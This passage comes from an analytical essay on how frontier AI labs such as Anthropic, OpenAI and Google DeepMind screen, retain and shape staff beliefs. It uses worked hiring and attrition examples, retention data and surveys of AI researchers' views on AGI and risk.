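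Sackett and colleagues provide some indirect support. They concluded that hiring methods work better on average when they sample the behaviour a job requires than when they look for general traits, and they counted "tell me about a time when" questions as samples of behaviour. For commitment, the closest sample is probably a time when the candidate made a sacrifice for something she believed in.

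The hypothetical question may also reward lying. The person on Blind who said they would be unhappy if the stock collapsed thought the interviewer disliked the answer. If interviewers do mark people down for admitting this, they favour both candidates who don't mind losing money and those willing to lie about it, and they can't easily tell the two apart.

In the same experiment, Levashina and Campion found that follow-up questions increased faking, so they are less of a safeguard than they seem. One plausible explanation is that candidates can tell from a follow-up what the interviewer is looking for. Pelaez tells candidates to listen for such clues in how the interviewer frames each question.

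Follow-up questions may also work better when other people can check the answers. According to interviewing.io, Anthropic's interviewers consistently ask how candidates felt, both at the time and now. These questions can be revealing, but only the candidate knows the answers. If Lena claims that she persuaded an employer to delay an unsafe product, an interviewer would do better to ask who opposed her, what she put in writing and what happened to her afterwards, because former colleagues could contradict her on those points. Anthropic also asks referees how candidates handled conflict and ethical friction at work, interviewing.io reports. This would be a useful check if the referees were frank, but candidates choose referees who like them.

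### When the crowd changes

An interview's results also depend on who applies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply to a lab, 30% of them are committed to its mission, and 80% of the committed applicants and 30% of the rest pass the interview.

Then the lab raises its pay and 2,000 more people apply, none of them committed. The same 300 committed people are still there, but they are now 10% of the applicants. (Whether high pay really attracts less committed people is a separate question, which field experiments have tested.)

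| Step | Before the pay rise | After the pay rise |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Committed applicants | 300 | 300 |
| Committed applicants who pass | 80% of 300 = 240 | 80% of 300 = 240 |
| Other applicants | 700 | 2,700 |
| Other applicants who pass | 30% of 700 = 210 | 30% of 2,700 = 810 |
| Everyone who passes | 240 + 210 = 450 | 240 + 810 = 1,050 |
| Committed share of those who pass | 240 ÷ 450 = 53% | 240 ÷ 1,050 = 23% |

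The committed share of those who pass has fallen from just over half to under a quarter, even though the interviewers have changed nothing. To restore it to 53%, they would have to pass only 210 of the 2,700 uncommitted applicants, or about 8% instead of 30%. If coaching instead raised the uncommitted applicants' pass rate to 50%, the committed share would fall to 15%.

This invented interview is fairly good. Before the pay rise, its verdicts correlate with commitment at about .46, slightly better than the average structured interview does with job performance. A real culture interview could easily be worse. Dividing applicants into the committed and the uncommitted is also unrealistic, since most people care about both money and purpose, but the basic problem remains if commitment comes in degrees. A lab that becomes rich and famous needs a better interview just to keep hiring the same kind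 of people.

### Screening that works without detecting anything

Defenders of these interviews can reply that the interviews work partly by putting people off. Someone who hates the idea of discussing their moral failings with a stranger may never apply. Axios linked to a Blind thread about Anthropic's interview whose title mocks people who claim they aren't in it for the money. Whoever wrote it might be unhappy at Anthropic, and everyone saves time if such people go elsewhere.

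This effect could be large. In the example, if the interview's reputation kept away half of the 2,700 uncommitted applicants, 405 of them would pass instead of 810. The committed share of those who pass would then rise from 23% to 37% without interviewers getting any better at detecting commitment.

This works only if the interview puts off the uncommitted more than the committed. If it also drove away a third of the committed applicants, perhaps because they found it intrusive or sanctimonious, the share would be only 28%. And an hour of awkward conversation is little to put up with for a very well-paid job. Bloomberg's reporter said that even senior executives and experienced engineers were willing to take a call from Anthropic's recruiters, which suggests that the interview isn't deterring many people.

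The other part of the reply is that the question may influence people who get the job. An engineer whose interviewer asked about sacrificing revenue for safety has learned that colleagues consider this acceptable to discuss. Two years later she may find it easier to suggest delaying a launch, even if her interview answer was insincere. This is plausible, and it would be a good reason to keep asking the stock question even though it is a weak test. But the question could backfire if new employees conclude that the company talks about sacrifice only in interviews and doesn't mean it.

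### How a lab could find out

Josh Millet, who runs the hiring-test company Criteria Corp, claims in The State of AI that "values alignment" predicts who stays and who speaks up when doing so is risky for them. Research on fit modestly supports the claim about who stays. The claim about speaking up matters more for safety, and a lab could test it on its own staff.

The lab would need interviewers to record a numerical score for every candidate before anyone made a hiring decision. A second interviewer could score the same transcript without seeing the first score. If two trained people can't agree on who is committed, the interview can't be measuring commitment very well. The lab would then decide in advance which later behaviour counts as commitment. It might include raising safety concerns, turning down better-paid offers from rivals, or accepting a delay that cost the employee a bonus.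 The people judging this behaviour should not know the interview scores.

A lab never sees how the people it rejects would have behaved, which is the hardest part of testing its interview. It could hire some candidates who narrowly failed, or ask a new set of questions for a year without using the answers in its decisions. Testing current employees would be quicker, but they have already passed the old interview and absorbed the company's culture, and they have no job offer to win by faking. About 200 hires would let the lab detect a validity of .2 fairly reliably if it had a usable measure of commitment for each of them. It would need far more if only a few ever faced a situation that really tested their commitment.

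Anthropic's founders have described the criteria for its culture interview, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind's safety team and SpaceXAI have described their hiring stages. None of these accounts compares interview results with what employees later did. A lab may have made that comparison privately. It would have good reason to keep its scoring details secret, because coaches would teach them to candidates, but it could publish the validity estimate and sample size without revealing its questions.

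## How do self-selection, hiring and departures make staff more alike?

A company can end up with staff who agree with one another without anyone changing their mind. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider explained how in a 1987 paper, "The People Make the Place". In his attraction–selection–attrition theory, people apply to organisations where they expect to fit, organisations hire applicants with the qualities they want, and people who turn out not to fit leave. The theory concerns personality, values and attitudes. Schneider gave founders a large role because they choose the first staff, who attract and choose the next. He also worried that a company of similar people would be slow to innovate.

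Anthropic's early history fits the theory well. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. The founders' departure gave Anthropic a staff who mostly feared AI and slightly reduced the number of people at OpenAI who did.

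### How small differences add up

Suppose 40% of a lab's applicants believe AGI will arrive within five years. The lab hires 20% of the believers who apply and 10% of the others. Each year 10% of the believers on its staff leave, compared with 25% of the others, and the lab replaces everyone who leaves.

Out of every 1,000 applicants, the lab hires 80 of the 400 believers and 60 of the 600 others. Believers therefore make up 80 out of 140 new hires, or 57%. If the lab has 1,000 employees and 60% of them are believers at the start, the first year goes like this:

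| | Believers | Others | Total | Believers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Leave during the year | 60 | 100 | 160 | 38% |
| Replacements | 91 | 69 | 160 | 57% |
| Staff after one year | 631 | 369 | 1,000 | 63% |

New hires are less likely to be believers than existing staff are, but the people who leave are less likely still, so the share of believers on staff rises. It reaches 71% after five years and settles near 77%. By then, so few non-believers remain to leave that the lab loses as many believers each year as it hires.

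The final figure also follows from how long people stay. At these rates, believers stay ten years on average and the others four. The lab hires four believers for every three others, so in the long run it has 4 × 10 = 40 believers for every 3 × 4 = 12 others, or 77% believers. If both groups were equally likely to leave, the share would settle at 57%. If the lab hired applicants from both groups at equal rates but still lost the others faster, it would settle at about 63%.

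Growth weakens the effect of departures. If the same lab doubled in size every year, the believers' share would stay at about 60%, because most employees at any time would be recent hires. Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026, according to The Indian Express, so whom it hired has almost certainly shaped its workforce more than who left.

### Do organisations really become more alike?

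Most tests of the theory have measured personality. Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, compared the Myers–Briggs results of about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations. The Myers–Briggs test is a questionnaire that places people on four scales, including one from introversion to extraversion. Managers' personalities differed significantly between organisations.

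The effect was modest. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a later European study, reports that differences between organisations accounted for 24% of the variation in scores in the American study, or 16% after allowing for differences between industries. Roughly three-quarters or more of the variation was therefore among managers within the same organisation.

The European study covered 2,745 managers at 165 organisations in 30 countries. Personalities again differed between organisations, but agreement within them was only 10–39%, compared with 56–68% within countries. Few people choose their country the way they choose an employer, so members of a group can be fairly alike without selection. The study concluded that earlier warnings about sameness were unnecessary.

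Tests of the separate steps have given mixed results. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher offered people a choice of two jobs and found only weak support for the attraction step. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one job and those who chose the other. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* looked at who stayed and found no support for the theory. In a study of women, Denton (1999) found that groups with longer average service varied more in extraversion, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

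People may also resemble their colleagues because they do the same kind of work. Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998), in *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, studied 681 people at five organisations and found that occupation mattered as well as employer. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, studied 6,582 people and found similar personalities within both organisations and occupations. Machine-learning researchers at a lab might therefore be much alike even if the lab never asked applicants about its mission.

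Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) provide the best evidence on change over time in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, which uses data collected in several waves. They found that selection contributed most to similarity within organisations, while attraction contributed most to differences between them. If beliefs follow the same pattern, interviews affect how much a lab's staff agree more than departures do.

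But beliefs may not follow the same pattern. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (Giberson, Resick and Dickson, 2005) measured personal values as well as personality and found similarity within organisations in both. Values are closer to beliefs than personality is, but they are still much broader than a forecast about AGI. Forecasts may also be less stable, since someone who joined a lab expecting AGI in 2060 could easily have changed that date two years later, while their personality will probably be much the same.

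### Changing people after they join

In psychology, socialisation is the process by which newcomers take on an organisation's attitudes and habits. It can make staff more alike, as selection can, so a survey taken on a single day cannot show which of the two made them agree.

A second hypothetical lab has the same applicants as the first but hires believers and non-believers at equal rates. Each year, 15% of each group leaves and 24% of the non-believers come to share the belief. This lab also settles at 77% believers. A survey would give the same results at both labs, even though the second reached that share by persuading people rather than filtering them.

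To tell these effects apart, a researcher would have to survey people confidentially about their beliefs when they receive an offer and each year afterward, and record who leaves.

There is some evidence of social pressure at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion column, reports that former employees found it hard to contradict the house view on existential risk when talking to colleagues. This could mean that people came to agree or that they stopped arguing. Hindustan Times reports that Dario Amodei also addresses the whole company every two weeks in a meeting called Dario Vision Quest. These meetings probably spread his views, though they also give employees a regular chance to decide they disagree.

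In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Ivan Vendrov describes the pressure he felt as a junior employee in 2022 and 2023, cautioning that he is writing from memory about one person's experience. Within weeks he doubted that the work served the mission. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*, he recalls his gut telling him "we're not doing what matters", but he could not win any of the arguments. He concluded that he needed better arguments. Someone else in his position might have concluded that their colleagues were right, and would now be counted as a believer in a survey.

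### Who applies

Mentioning a social purpose in a job advert changes who responds to it. Vanessa Burbano tested this in two field experiments on online freelance marketplaces, published in 2016. She told randomly chosen workers about the employer's social responsibility before they named their price. Those workers were willing to accept less pay, and in one of the experiments the effect was strongest among the best performers.

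Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-entry business and randomly varied its job adverts. More people applied when an advert mentioned the firm's social purpose, and the people it attracted were more productive and did better work. An employer that talks about its mission may therefore attract more applicants and better workers, as well as improve its image.

Neither experiment measured whether the recruits agreed with one another. Both also used purposes that few people would object to. The Google DeepMind safety team's advert, with its premises about AGI, probably divides readers far more sharply than a promise to help the poor.

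Many people enter AI safety work through a fairly small network. MATS, a research programme, pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors, some of whom work at frontier labs. Anthropic runs its own fellowship. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, has listed lab jobs on its job board. A physicist who thinks the danger is overblown could apply but has little reason to spend months on a fellowship about it.

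Personal contacts narrow the pool of recruits further. Vendrov was choosing between Anthropic and a two-month contract at OpenAI, where he would have worked with a friend. He chose Anthropic because of a lunch conversation with one of its co-founders about how to make AI go well, particularly the co-founder's claim to be trusted by serious people in Washington. Someone uninterested in that subject might have had the same conversation and taken another job.

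Engineers often come from other tech companies. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, lists Google, Meta and Stripe as the companies Anthropic hires from most, and Google and Meta also top OpenAI's list. These hires may have nearly identical CVs but very different views about AGI.

### Who gets in

Interviewers can favour people like themselves without meaning to. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed people who made hiring decisions at elite American law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed recruitment at one firm. Interviewers cared a lot about cultural fit, which they judged partly by whether a candidate shared their hobbies, experiences and manner. Some asked themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded at an airport with the candidate. Interviewers sometimes gave this feeling of similarity more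 weight than skill.

Rivera's findings apply to labs only by analogy, because the firms she studied were not looking for beliefs about the future of technology. But what she found could easily happen in a values interview too. An interviewer who spent her university years discussing AI risk may find a candidate thoughtful because he uses the phrases she and her friends used. A candidate who developed equally serious worries while working on aircraft safety may sound to her as if he has missed the point.

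Daniela Amodei's advice to write down values and assess them objectively should help with this, since it gives interviewers something to judge besides whether they enjoy a candidate's company. It would not help much if the written criterion itself rewarded similarity. A scoring guide for "mission alignment", for example, might just make interviewers more consistent in preferring people who share their view of the mission.

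Vendrov's recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. A candidate's answer to such a question can reveal how generous he is. He also learns from it what his future colleagues consider normal, so it is hard to separate selection from socialisation.

### Who leaves

Vendrov resigned after about eight months, before any of his equity had vested. As Schneider's theory predicts, someone who doubted the approach left, which slightly raised the average belief in it among those who remained.

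People can also stop fitting because the company has changed. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), current and former staff said the lab had become more focused on its Gemini models and had tightened its rules on publishing research. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, then had to build products for Google. If enough of them leave, Google DeepMind will have a staff who prefer building products, even if it never screened candidates for that preference.

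The most quoted figures on retention come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that compared how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. The table shows them alongside Nolan's figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks research and engineering staff.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
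| Anthropic | 80% | 22, in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2, in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7, in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3, in 2025 |

SignalFire counted people hired at least two years earlier. Fortune (2025) wrongly described the 80% as covering everyone hired over the last two years, which would include people who had only just started. According to TechRepublic, Anthropic's figure covers hires from 2021 to early 2023, when the company was small, so its two-point lead over Google DeepMind could be chance. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left the newer labs out of its long-term comparison because they lacked enough history.

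SignalFire's data come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and do not always update. TechRepublic named two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing their profiles. SignalFire would count such people as still working at Anthropic.

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. If these ratios compare numbers of people, they partly reflect the size of the companies. For example, if a lab with 2,000 engineers and a lab with 500 each lose 2% of their engineers to the other, 40 people go one way and 10 the other. The ratio is four to one even though the labs are equally attractive to engineers. SignalFire acknowledged that some of the imbalance was to be expected.

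SignalFire has a commercial interest in the subject. It invests in AI start-ups, helps them recruit, and promotes the database behind the report as an advantage over other investors. It does not list any frontier lab among its notable investments. It attributes Anthropic's retention to autonomy and an unusual culture, but LinkedIn profiles cannot establish why people stay.

Zeki's ratios are an even worse measure of loyalty, because they depend on growth. A lab that loses 70 people has a ratio of 22 if it hires 1,540, but only 1 if it just replaces those who left. The ratios do show where people went. A quarter of those who left Google DeepMind over the past year joined Anthropic.

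Anthropic's stock-market filing reported about 1% regrettable attrition in the year to 30 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. SignalFire's figure of 80% retention over two years implies a much higher loss, about 10.6% a year, but it counts every departure. Regrettable attrition counts only the people each employer decides it would have liked to keep.

This makes the 1% a poor guide to whether departures are making Anthropic's staff more alike. If a persistent critic of the company's strategy resigned and her manager was glad she left, the figure might not include her. Dario Amodei's statement that more than three-quarters of the first 100 employees remain is more informative, because it reflects all departures from that group, whether or not the company regretted them.

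### Does the mission explain why people stay?

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that several employees had refused offers from Meta. He accused Meta of trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he said could not be bought. Refusing a large offer is better evidence of commitment than a good interview answer. But an engineer who cared only about money might also have refused if she expected her Anthropic shares to rise enough.

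Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* put Anthropic's last valuation at about $180 billion in late 2025, and the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* put it at $965 billion after a funding round in 2026. Ignoring the effect of newly issued shares, a holding worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth more than $5 million at the later one. Most of this rise fell within the year for which Anthropic reported 1% regrettable attrition, so attrition that year is a poor measure of employees' loyalty, since they also had a financial reason to stay.

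Share prices explain SignalFire's older figures less well. OpenAI's value also rose steeply over the same period, yet it kept only 67% of its staff. A leadership crisis in late 2023 may account for some of the difference. Google DeepMind kept 78% without the prospect of a stock-market listing and, as far as outsiders know, without a values interview for most candidates. A lab can apparently keep staff about as well as Anthropic does without mission screening.

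Google DeepMind may have had other ways of keeping its staff. Fortune mentioned that rival companies were using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor for a time. British courts enforce reasonable noncompetes, while California enforces almost none. These agreements could have kept some engineers in London from leaving, but they are unlikely to explain why people stayed at Anthropic in San Francisco.

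Unvested stock probably matters more at Anthropic now than it did then. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Technology companies often make new employees wait a year for their first shares. When Vendrov resigned after eight months, a friend was impressed that he hadn't waited for his first shares. If the same rule still applies, about half the staff would lose all their shares by leaving today. Kedrosky is an outsider, and Anthropic has not confirmed his estimate.

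People also like working for a company that is winning. SignalFire suggested that Claude's popularity with developers helped Anthropic recruit them. Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in mid-2023, and about 2 in 2026. Staff told Nolan that people left partly because they were frustrated with Google's place in the AI race, and partly because of rivals' job offers and shares. A strong new model from Google could bring some of them back without changing anyone's beliefs.

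Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes it easier to test these explanations. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question on the day trading began. If money was the main thing keeping people, early employees with cheap, vested shares should leave in larger numbers once they are free to sell, while newer colleagues wait. If the mission was keeping them, the two groups should differ much less. But a departure would not prove that someone never cared about the mission, since a newly rich believer might resign to fund safety research. Anthropic would therefore need to know what departing employees believed, as well as how many left.

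## How alike are frontier lab staff in what they believe?

Nobody outside the labs knows how similar their staff's beliefs are. To find out, a researcher would have to ask a representative sample of employees at named labs specific questions, such as when they expect AGI and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and then ask AI researchers elsewhere the same questions. No such survey appears to be public, although a lab may well have surveyed its own staff privately.

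The beliefs of lab staff need to be compared with those of outsiders. Critics might call a lab a cult if 80% of its staff expected AGI by 2035, but that figure would be weak evidence if 75% of researchers elsewhere expected the same.

Conjecture (2023), a small AI company, surveyed its own staff in April 2023 and published the results from 23 people. On one question about the chance of human extinction from advanced AI, the median answer was 80%. Most forecasts for AGI were either 2030 or 2035. Conjecture is not a frontier lab, but its survey shows that a company's staff can mostly agree that AI is dangerous while disagreeing about when AGI will arrive.

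### Measuring agreement

Suppose three people at lab A put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and 30%, and three people at lab B put it at 0%, 5% and 10%. The average is 20% at lab A, 5% at lab B and 12.5% overall. One way to measure how much the two labs differ is to calculate what share of the variation in all six answers comes from the difference between the labs' averages.

| Step | Sum | Result |
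|---|---|---|
| Total: each answer's distance from 12.5, squared | 2.5² + 7.5² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 7.5² + 2.5² | 587.5 |
| Between labs: each person's lab average against 12.5 | 6 × 7.5² | 337.5 |
| Within lab A: each answer against 20 | 10² + 0² + 10² | 200 |
| Within lab B: each answer against 5 | 5² + 0² + 5² | 50 |
| Share between labs | 337.5 ÷ 587.5 | 57% |

Dividing each sum by six would give a variance without changing the percentage. About 57% of the variance is between the labs, so knowing where someone works would help a good deal in guessing their answer. In the previous section's study of American managers' personalities, the equivalent share was 24%.

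The 57% does not mean that 57% of staff agree with one another, and it does not show whether hiring or persuasion produced the gap. With only six people, the gap could also be due to chance. Randomly splitting their answers into two groups of three would produce a gap at least as large one time in five.

The figure is also a poor guide to how alike people are within each lab. If everyone at lab B raised their estimate by 40 points, the share between labs would rise to 79%, but lab B's staff would disagree with one another as much as before. The standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average, is a better measure of agreement within a lab. It is 10 points at lab A and 5 at lab B. Lab B's is smaller partly because estimates can't go below zero. To call either lab unusually uniform, a researcher would need to know the standard deviation for people outside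 it.

For multiple-choice questions, a simple measure of agreement is the chance that two people picked at random give the same answer. In the earlier example of a lab where 77% of staff believe AGI is near, that chance is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%. An even split would give 50%.

### The nearest surveys

Some recent studies of AI researchers have included lab staff, but too few of them to describe any one lab. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports what people in academia, industry and AI safety said about catastrophic risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger survey of people who had written AI papers, which the team first reported in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Of the three studies in the table, only *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*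 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) counted frontier lab staff separately. It used long interviews about AI systems that could take over AI research.

| Study | When | Invited | Took part | From frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Published in 2025 | 1,090 | 111 (10%) | Not separated; 16% worked in industry |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 started (7.6%); 4,260 analysed | Not separated; 23% worked in industry or government |
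| Field and colleagues | August and September 2025 | 182 | 25 (14%) | Seven current and four former staff |

Even studies that recruit AI risk experts reach few lab staff. Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

In Field's survey, views on AI risk varied more by speciality than by whether people worked in industry. He asked whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The averages suggest groups of about seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry, so the small gap between industry and academia could easily be chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is less likely to be chance, but most of the safety researchers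 came from a single fellowship programme. If that gap holds more widely, staff at a lab that recruited heavily from the AI safety community, as Anthropic did at first, would differ more from the rest of the field than staff at a lab that hired engineers from other technology companies.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found only modest differences between sectors. Researchers at firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7% of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% at universities. The survey is more useful for showing how divided researchers are overall. Asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Two respondents picked at random would have given the same answer only 38% of the time, when the minimum with three options is 33%. A lab could therefore be much more uniform than the field and still contain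 plenty of disagreement. The answers date from summer 2024, and AI has advanced so much since then that many respondents may have changed their minds.

The interviews suggest a sharper divide. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. All the lab researchers had thought seriously about such scenarios, and they said that colleagues regularly discussed them and that their superiors encouraged this. One academic said that raising the same ideas at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

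These results don't necessarily contradict the surveys. "Industry" in a survey can mean a bank or a small start-up, but the interviewers counted only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as frontier labs. Seven current employees are too few to represent five companies. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. The interviewers also asked for people who might disagree, so they may have found more dissenters than a random sample would. Participants generally said their colleagues thought as they did, but that is second-hand evidence.

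Low response rates make these results less certain, because people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. If worried employees were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, then at a lab where 30% of staff were worried, 46% of respondents would be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much results depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on AI existential risk, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at between 40% and 60%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports that AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The average is so much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

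The choice of outside group would also affect any comparison with lab staff. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts whom the Pew Research Center had surveyed a year earlier. A lab where 45% of staff held that view would be more optimistic than the practitioners but less optimistic than Pew's experts.

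Political donations are a poor substitute for a survey. American campaigns must report the employers of people who give more than $200, so anyone can add up what lab staff gave to each party. But many employees give nothing, and foreigners without permanent residence are not allowed to. A donation to a Democrat doesn't show when the donor expects AGI. Open letters, which a later section covers, show only the views of people willing to sign them.

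### Hao's account of belief in AGI

The best-known description of a shared faith inside a lab comes from Karen Hao, a reporter who gained unusual access to OpenAI and wrote *Empire of AI*. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she called the quest for AGI "a faith-based idea" rather than a scientific one. She told Big Think that Altman seeks an unusual degree of alignment among employees through a "quasi-religious sense of purpose". According to The Next Web (2020), her earlier article on OpenAI reported that employees' pay depended on how well they adhered to the company's Charter. If so, staff had a financial reason to sound like believers, and some of the agreement that visitors noticed may not have reflected what staff believed.

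In a broadcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hao described two factions at OpenAI, "boomers" who expect AGI to bring utopia and "doomers" who expect it to destroy humanity. She said that both think AGI is coming soon and conclude that they must control it themselves. If she is right, nearly all staff would agree in a survey that AGI will transform the world, but they would split over whether people should look forward to it.

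Hao's own reporting also contains the most direct evidence on staff beliefs at any frontier lab. In *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, Hao (2020) reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Their estimates "differ widely", she wrote, and half the lab thought AGI was likely within 15 years. The vote was mostly for fun, and OpenAI has hired so many people since that the results may be weak evidence of what current staff believe.

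Whether "faith" is the right word depends on how people would respond to contrary evidence. In 22 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, participants discussed milestones they expected or evidence that would change their minds, which seems unlike religious faith. One former lab researcher said people in labs were confident because they had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be wrong. But people can have good reasons for a belief and still hold it too confidently, particularly if their colleagues share it and their equity gives them a financial reason to believe it. Some participants acknowledged that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs.

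Hao supports her case with a survey in which roughly 75% of AI researchers outside industry did not think the field was on the path to AGI. She may have meant a survey, described by O'Donovan and colleagues, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That is a narrower claim, because a researcher could reject scaling and still expect AGI from a different method. Hao is also a severe critic of the AI companies, which she compares to colonial empires. Her interviews are good evidence that OpenAI has fervent believers, but not of how common they are.

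### What colleagues disagree about

Lab staff probably agree more than other AI researchers do that AI matters enormously. Few people would join a frontier lab if they thought its main product was a fad, although one lab scientist told Field and colleagues that some people at the labs may not be "believers in AGI". People who agree that AI is important can still disagree about most other things. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, people who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But 5% of them also named existential risk or alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable.

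Views on timing and speed differ even among people who expect AI to automate their own work. One frontier lab scientist told interviewers that the moment when AI begins to improve itself is like an "event horizon" that they could not see beyond. Another thought the change would be "much more gradual" and was already under way. People who have left can also differ from those who stayed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he thought the company was "fairly close" to AGI but unprepared for it, and he suspected that others who had resigned felt the same.

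The clearest public disagreement about risk comes from Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, even though it screens recruits for their beliefs about AGI. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Most people in AI safety think this will happen without a massive effort to prevent it. Shah still finds the danger plausible enough to devote his career to it. In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team separately rated a list of arguments that AGI would bring ruin. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* tabulates where they agreed and disagreed.

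These examples show that a team can screen for a premise without making everyone draw the same conclusion from it. They are weaker evidence of diverse beliefs across a whole lab, because safety researchers like to argue in public and these ones differ within a fairly narrow range. The disagreements between Shah and his critics might seem minor to a professor who thinks AGI is a century away.

On policy, people agree more about precautions than about limits. *New Survey*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), drew responses from 51 of 92 invited experts at labs, universities and civil society groups. It found broad agreement on many safety practices, although the organisers had chosen people who already specialised in the subject. Almost all of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 favoured more transparency about automated AI research, but they split over "red lines", or thresholds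 that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One lab scientist said that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another expected any threshold set now to look silly later, and worried that it would block useful progress.

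## Do rapid growth and large pay packages weaken a founding mission?

Most of Anthropic's employees joined after it had become rich and well known. According to the stock-market filing cited by The Indian Express, its headcount grew from about 940 to about 5,300 in the 21 months to late September 2026. Even if nobody left, at least 82% of the staff at the end of that period had joined during it. If people left at about 10.6% a year, the rate implied by SignalFire's older retention figures, the share was closer to 85%.

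OpenAI has grown at a similar pace. It had about 770 employees during its leadership crisis in November 2023 and roughly 4,000 at the end of 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. At least 81% of its employees at the end of 2025 had therefore joined in the previous two years or so.

Mission dilution happens when a smaller share of staff joined for the founding purpose, or when that purpose carries less weight in decisions. Growth can lower the share of committed staff while raising their number. Suppose 80% of Anthropic's 940 employees in 2024 had joined for the mission, as had half of the 4,360 added since, and nobody had left. The committed share would have fallen to 55%, but their number would have risen from about 750 to about 2,930. A safety team recruiting inside the company would have nearly four times as many committed people to choose from. However, an engineer who wanted to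 delay a launch for safety reasons would be more likely to have colleagues who didn't understand why the delay mattered.

Anthropic warned investors that competition, senior departures or very rapid growth could pull the company away from its mission and damage its culture, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article on the company's filing. But a Barron's article republished by Mint counted 88 risk factors in the filing, and lawyers write such lists partly to protect companies from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that the founders are worried.

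### Doubts about newer staff

Axios reported that Dario Amodei had doubts about newer employees' motives. This is better evidence of worry, but it rests on one unnamed source and includes no examples or numbers. The claim is plausible because people who joined in 2026 were getting shares in one of the world's most valuable companies, while those who joined in 2021 were betting on an unproven start-up. Amodei sounded more confident about his staff when he spoke to investors in November 2026.

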